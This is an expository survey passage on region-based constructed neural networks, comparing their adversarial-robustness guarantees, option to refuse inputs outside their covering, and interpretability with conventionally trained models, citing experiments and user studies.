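Straight-line distance works better. Hagai and Weiss tested it on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs against frogs, where guessing is right half the time. They compared it with a conventionally trained network and with TRADES, a method that searches for harmful changes and trains the network to resist them. They tuned TRADES separately for each pair, against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel. The table gives mean accuracy on new images when an attacker may change each image within the stated limit.

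| Classifier | No change | Up to 8/255 in each pixel | Straight-line distance up to 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75% | 59% | 53% |
| Conventional training | 86% | 32% | 13% |
| TRADES | 93% | 73% | 28% |

On the training images, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 100 percent under both attacks, as the theorem predicts for well-separated classes. TRADES scored 75 and 29 percent. On new images, TRADES did better than the nearest-neighbour rule against the attack it was trained to resist and much worse against the other. The results for the two trained networks may be too high, because Hagai and Weiss had to search for successful attacks and could have missed some. They could compute the nearest-neighbour results exactly.

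Hagai and Weiss don't recommend the rule for classifying images by their pixels, because it is too inaccurate. The guarantee also needs classes that don't overlap. When classes overlap, as with noisy labels, the rule's accuracy under attack approaches zero as the data grows, according to earlier work by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri that Hagai and Weiss cite.

A box covering doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 3.99 on a line, and class B has one at 8. Half the distance between the classes is about 2, but Daniel and Yeung's algorithm cuts the starting box in the middle, at 4, so moving the example at 3.99 by just over 0.01 changes its label. The safe radius of a box network depends on the distance from each example to the edge of its class's region, which the algorithm doesn't control.

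A designer can at least compute that distance, because the regions are known. For classifiers that compare an input with stored points, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives algorithms that compute the exact size of the smallest change that alters the label. The algorithms work for individual inputs, so a system could report the safe radius with each answer.

No distance of this kind covers every harmless change. Moving a white stroke two columns to the side changes some pixels by the full 1.0, far beyond the safe radius for MNIST, but a person would still read the same digit. Yang and colleagues warn that such distances capture only a small part of possible attacks.

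### Refusing to answer outside the covering

Defenders of coverings can reply that a modest guarantee is still useful if its limits are precise. An engineer may have reference cases that a system must get right, and a covering can ensure that it does. A covering also has an explicit boundary, so the network can pass any case outside it to a person instead of answering.

Daniel and Yeung's covering contains the information needed to refuse an input until the filling step gives every empty box a class. To keep the option of refusing, a designer would leave those boxes empty and accept an answer only when the input lies in a box with training examples. The older ball networks have an "unidentified" answer, and the original triangulation networks have an "unknown" label.

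If the boundary is the smallest box around all the training data, there is a guaranteed upper limit on the probability that the network refuses a new case from the same source. Suppose 105 training flowers and one new flower arrive in random order. With four measurements, at most eight of the 106 flowers determine the smallest box around them all. The new flower can lie outside the box around the other 105 only if it is one of those eight, so the probability is at most 8/106, or about 7.5 percent. For n measurements and N training examples, the limit is 2n/(N + 1).

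For MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, this is 2.6 percent. But a box around all the images also contains random grey patterns and almost any other picture with a black edge, so it would reject few unsuitable inputs. A grid fine enough to separate the digits would reject nearly every new image. A useful boundary lies between the two, and choosing it requires testing on both genuine new cases and inputs the network should reject.

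Refusing inputs outside the covering doesn't prevent errors inside it. An occupied box may contain only one training example, and a new point elsewhere in the box can belong to another class. Refusal also doesn't require a constructed network. The same boxes can screen inputs for a conventionally trained network, which would classify the points inside the covering and may well be more accurate there.

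### When the labels differ from what the designers want

Even a network that reproduced the label of every possible mango would only be as good as the labels. If 1 percent of 60,000 training labels are wrong, a network that is correct by construction must repeat all 600 mistakes. If the person who labelled the mangoes preferred sour ones, the network will choose sour mangoes even for people who like sweet ones.

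Labels also don't record how serious each error is. Hussain and colleagues give the example of sorting news articles by topic. If few articles are relevant, a classifier that rejects every article has a low error rate but is useless. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that errors on rare classes hardly affect overall accuracy. A bound on the overall error rate has the same problem, because a limit of 10 percent allows a network to be wrong about every member of a class that makes up 5 percent of cases.

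Researchers disagree more broadly about specifications in proposals for provably safe AI. These proposals generally call for a mathematical model of the world, a formal definition of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the AI system keeps to them. Critics argue that nobody knows how to define harm formally for a system that acts in the open world, and that a proof about a model guarantees nothing where the model is wrong. Even a small omission can let a wrong program satisfy its specification. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list didn't require the result to be in the list, a program that returned a number above every element would be provably correct. Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. They argue that a proof that a controller never lets a reactor exceed a certain temperature would be valuable by itself, and that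 other people can inspect and correct a written specification. The two sides disagree largely about whether enough of the serious risks can be put into such limited, checkable terms.

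## Can people understand a network built from regions?

A person can know what every node in a network stands for and still be unable to predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes. Designers of constructed networks call them interpretable because their nodes stand for known regions, but this doesn't show that people can do either.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

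- Simulatability: a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure well enough to know, for example, whether it will settle on a unique solution.

Researchers still use these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The table applies the same terms to the constructed networks.

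| Design | Can a person work through it? | What does a part stand for? | Is the building process predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Yes, with few boxes and coordinates | A limit on one coordinate | It always ends, but random ties can change the result |
| Nearest-example cells | Only with few stored examples | A comparison of two examples | Yes, the data determine the result |
| Balls | Yes, with few balls and coordinates | A centre and a radius | The order of the examples can change the result |
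| Trees | Yes, if the tree is shallow and its tests are short | A yes-or-no test | Yes, once the designer has chosen a linear classifier |
| Polytopes | Only with few inputs | One face of a region | No, gradient descent finds the faces |
| Triangulations | Only with few inputs | One example's share in the answer | Yes with fixed labels, apart from ties |
| Collapsing layers | In two dimensions, by drawing | A whole layer stands for a class, a single node for nothing familiar | Yes, after the designer has chosen angles, axes and tips |

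Constructed networks have their clearest advantage in the last column. Anyone can prove that the box algorithm ends, but Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual training methods will work on a new problem. This kind of understanding mainly helps the engineer who builds the network. Someone who is refused a loan needs to follow the decision or know what the network's parts mean.

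### The argument for models that explain themselves

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should be able to understand models for high-stakes decisions from the start. The usual alternative is to keep a complicated model and fit a second, simpler model to its predictions. Rudin objects that the second model can't match the first completely, because then nobody would need the first. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent. Even when they agree, they may use different information. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, the second model can use race instead, because race correlates with both.

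COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error. Rudin reports that three rules found by the CORELS algorithm are as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

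Those rules are a covering by boxes. Each rule defines a box by setting limits on age, sex or the number of offences, and a person counts as high-risk if at least one box contains them. A constructed network could represent the rules with a few step nodes, three AND nodes and an OR node.

The case for region-based networks is strongest when the regions are as simple as in a box network that calls a mango good because its colour is between 0.3 and 0.6 and its softness between 0.4 and 0.7. The network uses those four limits to calculate its answer, so they explain the answer exactly. The builder can also list the training mangoes in the box. If an expert objects to the label, the builder can change it for that box alone. In the tree version of the network, this means connecting one AND node to a different class, and the answers for mangoes outside the box stay the same. In a conventionally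 trained network, changing one weight can affect answers across much of the input space.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. Interpretability has no all-purpose definition, but for structured data a useful measure is often how few elements a model has, because people can handle only about seven at once. A network built from regions does not necessarily use meaningful features or have few enough elements for people to understand.

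### How long the description is

Ten boxes in two dimensions have at most 40 limits, four for each box. If nine cuts produced the boxes, nine thresholds and the four sides of the starting box are enough to describe them all. A person can draw the boxes on paper and read off the answer for any point.

Hajnal's smallest single network for MNIST has 278 first-layer nodes with 784 weights each, which makes 217,952 weights. The table compares how many numbers are needed to state the regions of several coverings.

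| Covering | Regions | Numbers in their description |
|---|---|---|
| Ten boxes in two dimensions | 10 | At most 40 limits |
| Lee and colleagues' smallest polytopes for the MNIST digits | 10 | 36,848 weights |
| Hajnal's tree for MNIST | 279 | 217,952 weights |
| Nearest-example cells for MNIST | 60,000 | 47 million pixel values |

A network can have few regions and still need a long description. There is only one polytope per digit, but each of the polytopes' 47 faces is defined by a weighted sum of 784 pixels.

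Lipton says that simulating a tree could mean either grasping all of it or following one input from the top to a leaf. Following one input is much easier, but still too hard here. A tree with 279 leaves must have some paths with at least nine tests. A typical digit has about 150 pixels that aren't black, so even someone who skips the black ones needs about 1,350 multiplications and as many additions to follow such a path. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) assumes that a mental calculation takes two seconds. At that rate, following the path takes 90 minutes.

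A conventionally trained network can be much smaller than one built from regions. The one Daniel and Yeung trained on two Iris coordinates has 32 hidden nodes, three outputs, and 195 weights and biases in total. This fits Lipton's view that no type of model is inherently transparent, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### What the numbers refer to

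A short description can still be meaningless to the reader. Lipton's second sense requires the inputs to be meaningful, which rules out anonymous or heavily processed features. Daniel and Yeung's boxes set limits on PCA coordinates, which are features of this heavily processed kind.

Suppose the first coordinate for Iris is 0.4 times sepal length, minus 0.1 times sepal width, plus 0.9 times petal length, plus 0.4 times petal width. A flower with measurements of 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 1.0 centimetres scores 5.7. So does one with measurements of 5.9, 3.0, 3.6 and 1.0, because its longer sepals make up for its shorter petals. The rule "the first coordinate is between 5 and 6" is exact, but a botanist would have no name for it. With four measurements, the coordinate might still be described roughly as overall size with an emphasis on the petals. For MNIST, each of the ten coordinates mixes 784 pixels,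 so the network applies 7,840 weights to the picture before it reaches the first box.

Reducing the inputs makes a network easier to simulate but harder to decompose. Nobody can draw a covering in the 13 dimensions of the original Wine measurements, which have familiar names. Reducing the inputs to two PCA coordinates makes it possible to draw the whole covering, but the axes no longer have familiar names.

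Even a limit on a named measurement can mislead. The box algorithm's first cut on sepal length in Iris, at 6.1 centimetres, is only the midpoint between the smallest and largest values, but a reader might take it for a natural border between species. Lipton gives a similar warning about linear models, where the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether old age and weak immunity are also included.

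A small decision tree that tests raw pixels can be easy to follow and still make no sense. The blog post *Interpretability in ML* describes a tree with three levels of single-pixel tests that classified 50 percent of MNIST digits correctly. The post's author couldn't see why the algorithm had chosen those pixels. A tree of the same size that used features such as the number of corners was easier to understand, since a 4 has more corners than a 7, but it was much less accurate.

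Lee and colleagues' four-faced polytope for the digit 0 is just as hard to understand, because most of the images it contains look nothing like a zero.

### Regions inside conventionally trained networks

A conventionally trained ReLU network also divides its input space into convex polytopes, one for each combination of active and inactive nodes that can occur. Within a polytope, the network's scores are weighted sums of the inputs, so the whole network can be rewritten as a decision tree. The tree tests whether each node in the first layer is active, then does the same for the next layer, with weights that depend on the earlier answers. Each leaf holds one formula for the scores. This tree gives exactly the same answers as the network, so it fully meets Rudin's demand for faithfulness.

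The number of cells is usually very large. With two inputs, the 32 hidden nodes of Daniel and Yeung's trained network can divide the plane into as many as 529 cells. With the ten coordinates they used for MNIST, the maximum is about 108 million. A single cell can also contain more than one class, since the border between two classes can run through it.

Hajnal's 278 hyperplanes could cut pixel space into as many as 2²⁷⁸ cells, but the tree groups those cells into 279 leaves, each with a single class and its own node. Other networks also have regions, but constructed networks have the advantage that someone can list the regions and point to the node for each one.

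In 2022, researchers proposed using polytopes to understand trained networks and called this the "polytope lens". They hoped it would help explain nodes that respond to several unrelated things. For many inputs to an image classifier and to the language model GPT-2, they recorded the activations (the outputs of the nodes in a layer) and grouped similar ones. Most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. Grouping the inputs only by which nodes were active also produced meaningful groups.

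They also counted the polytope boundaries between pairs of images, relative to the distance between their activations. Images of different classes had slightly more boundaries between them than images of the same class, and the difference was more robust in later layers. A further prediction held only in part, because the network's answer often changed in places with few boundaries as the researchers scaled activations up. Combinations of nodes found by a standard method also mostly had one meaning each, so the experiments didn't show that polytopes describe a network better than these combinations do. The researchers were unsure whether the approach was worth its complexity.

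*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks at regions of curved shapes inside a model. It studies sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers call these directions features and often assume that each stands for one concept. But in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for temperatures, ages or days of the week lie along curves. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly, so these curves affect what the model writes.

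A single straight direction can't follow a curve, but a small group of features can act together as coordinates for the whole curve, or each feature can respond to its own stretch, much as boxes cover a class. To test which happens, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known shapes. Small groups captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer active, unrelated features split each shape between them, and with far more, many overlapping features covered each shape. In Llama they found a fragmented mixture, which they call dilution.

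*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives temperature as an example. One feature, labelled as cold weather and its effects, responds at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, responds at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests a continuous scale. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude each other, and examine each group as a whole.

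Constructed networks have the same limitation. If eight boxes cover a ring-shaped class, the list of boxes is complete and exact, but someone who reads the bounds of one box can't tell that the class is a ring.

### Proving a region for a trained network

A person affected by a decision may need only the region around one input. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, compute such regions for conventionally trained networks. Each explanation is a condition, with a proof that the network assigns the same class to every input that satisfies it.

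Suppose a network chooses class A whenever x + y is above 1, and the input is (2, 1). The statement "x = 2 and y = 1" contradicts the statement "the network doesn't choose A". A technique called Craig interpolation uses the proof of this contradiction to extract a more general condition that still contradicts the second statement. This condition could be x + y ≥ 3, or x + y > 1, which covers all of class A. Earlier methods limited each input separately, which gives boxes such as x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 0. Conditions from interpolation can also express how inputs trade off against each other, such as age against cholesterol in a network that predicts heart attack risk.

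The table gives averages per explained input for one version of the method. The last column shows the result of removing every unnecessary inequality, within a limit of two hours per dataset.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden nodes | Inequalities | Time | After shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 s | 3.8 inequalities, 17 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 46 | 0.3 s | Out of time |
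| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10 s | Out of time |

The lengths before shortening are close to one inequality per hidden node plus one per rival class (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the method first roughly writes out the polytope that contains the input and the conditions for the chosen class to score highest. That description is faithful, but 209 inequalities over pixels are no easier to read than Hajnal's hyperplanes. The about four inequalities for heart attack risk are few enough for a person to consider.

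So a provable region no longer requires a constructed network. But a constructed network's regions cover every answer it gives, while Labbaf and colleagues have to compute a new region for each input that no existing region covers.

### Whether clear models help people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested with 3,800 participants whether simple, visible models help people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. All four groups saw the same predictions, so any differences between them came from how the model was presented.

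In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have made them more accurate on average.

The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its errors better than before. In a fourth, the difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual.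 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

A constructed network could give such a warning automatically for inputs outside its covering, if its regions are tight enough. A single box around all the training apartments could contain this apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because each of those numbers can be ordinary on its own.

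Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights, which is closer to the choice between a linear model and boxes or trees. They asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms based on six attributes, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Some people saw a decision tree with two or three levels, some saw the weights of a linear model, and some saw either one at random. Participants had to rely on memory for half of the task.

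| Explanation and data | Correct with the explanation in view | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Tree, wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Weights, wines | No significant difference | 72.3% |

The trees were easier to use than to remember. They matched the network in 90 percent of cases, so anyone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90 percent. Participants scored well below that, even though the trees had at most eight leaves and the study had already excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

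Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network would give a different answer. For wines, 43.6 percent of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8 percent with trees. The lower rate for trees is surprising, because a tree shows the exact threshold to cross. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that people tried to recall the thresholds and so made changes that were too cautious.

A small study of models with explicit regions had a more favourable result. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, a model that adds up one contribution per input, each taken from a curve. Simple thresholds on the other inputs determine which curve applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The 25 participants answered 54 percent of questions about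 the effect of the hour correctly with CALM, and 34 percent with a model that shows combinations of inputs as heatmaps. The 13 participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning answered 65 and 31 percent correctly. But the study didn't balance the order of the models or the datasets, so practice or easier data may explain part of the difference. CALM was also less accurate than XGBoost on 15 of 24 tables, which suggests that Rudin's optimism about accuracy doesn't always hold, even for structured data.

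### Explanations that point to similar examples

A network built from balls or triangulations could explain its answer differently, by listing the training examples that led to it. This relies on the network's measure of similarity matching the person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, a conventionally trained image network that compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training images.

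Researchers trained a network to recognise bird species, then changed pixel values by at most 8/255, too little for a person to notice. The network still identified the right species, but it now matched a stored picture of a bird's head to the new bird's stomach. In another test, they compressed the training images of half the species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The network's similarity scores dropped sharply on uncompressed pictures of those species, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The network had partly learned to recognise traces of compression, and its explanations did not show this.

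These tests involved no human participants, and they concern similarity between learned features. A ball or triangulation network that compares the original measurements avoids the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found. But when those measurements are pixels, a shifted 1 can be closer to a 7 than to another 1. If the designer first reduces images to a few learned features, as in SIMAP's MNIST experiment, the problem with learned features could return.

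Experiments with people have had mixed results. *EPIC* (2025) used parts of similar images to explain the decisions of trained image classifiers. Participants were confident about the correct predictions but had trouble recognising the wrong ones. In a second test, participants used the explanations to guess which of two classes the model had chosen, and they were right more often than chance.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study of a program that drives a simulated racing car. The study compared two groups of 25 people, one given explanations based on typical situations and the other given no explanation. The explanations helped people anticipate the program's failures but didn't make people more confident overall.

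The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance. It describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones. In another study, with 25 participants, people understood a model better when it had fewer irrelevant inputs, its errors were less random and the border between its answers was simpler. This second result favours coverings with a few large regions over those that fit every training example.

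None of the works on constructed networks discussed here reports a test with users, so their claims of transparency rest on the structure of the networks. Researchers could test these claims directly by showing people a box covering of a familiar data table, asking them to predict its outputs, and checking whether they notice when it is wrong. They should include an ordinary decision tree of the same size for comparison, since a tree can offer the same kind of explanation without a neural network.
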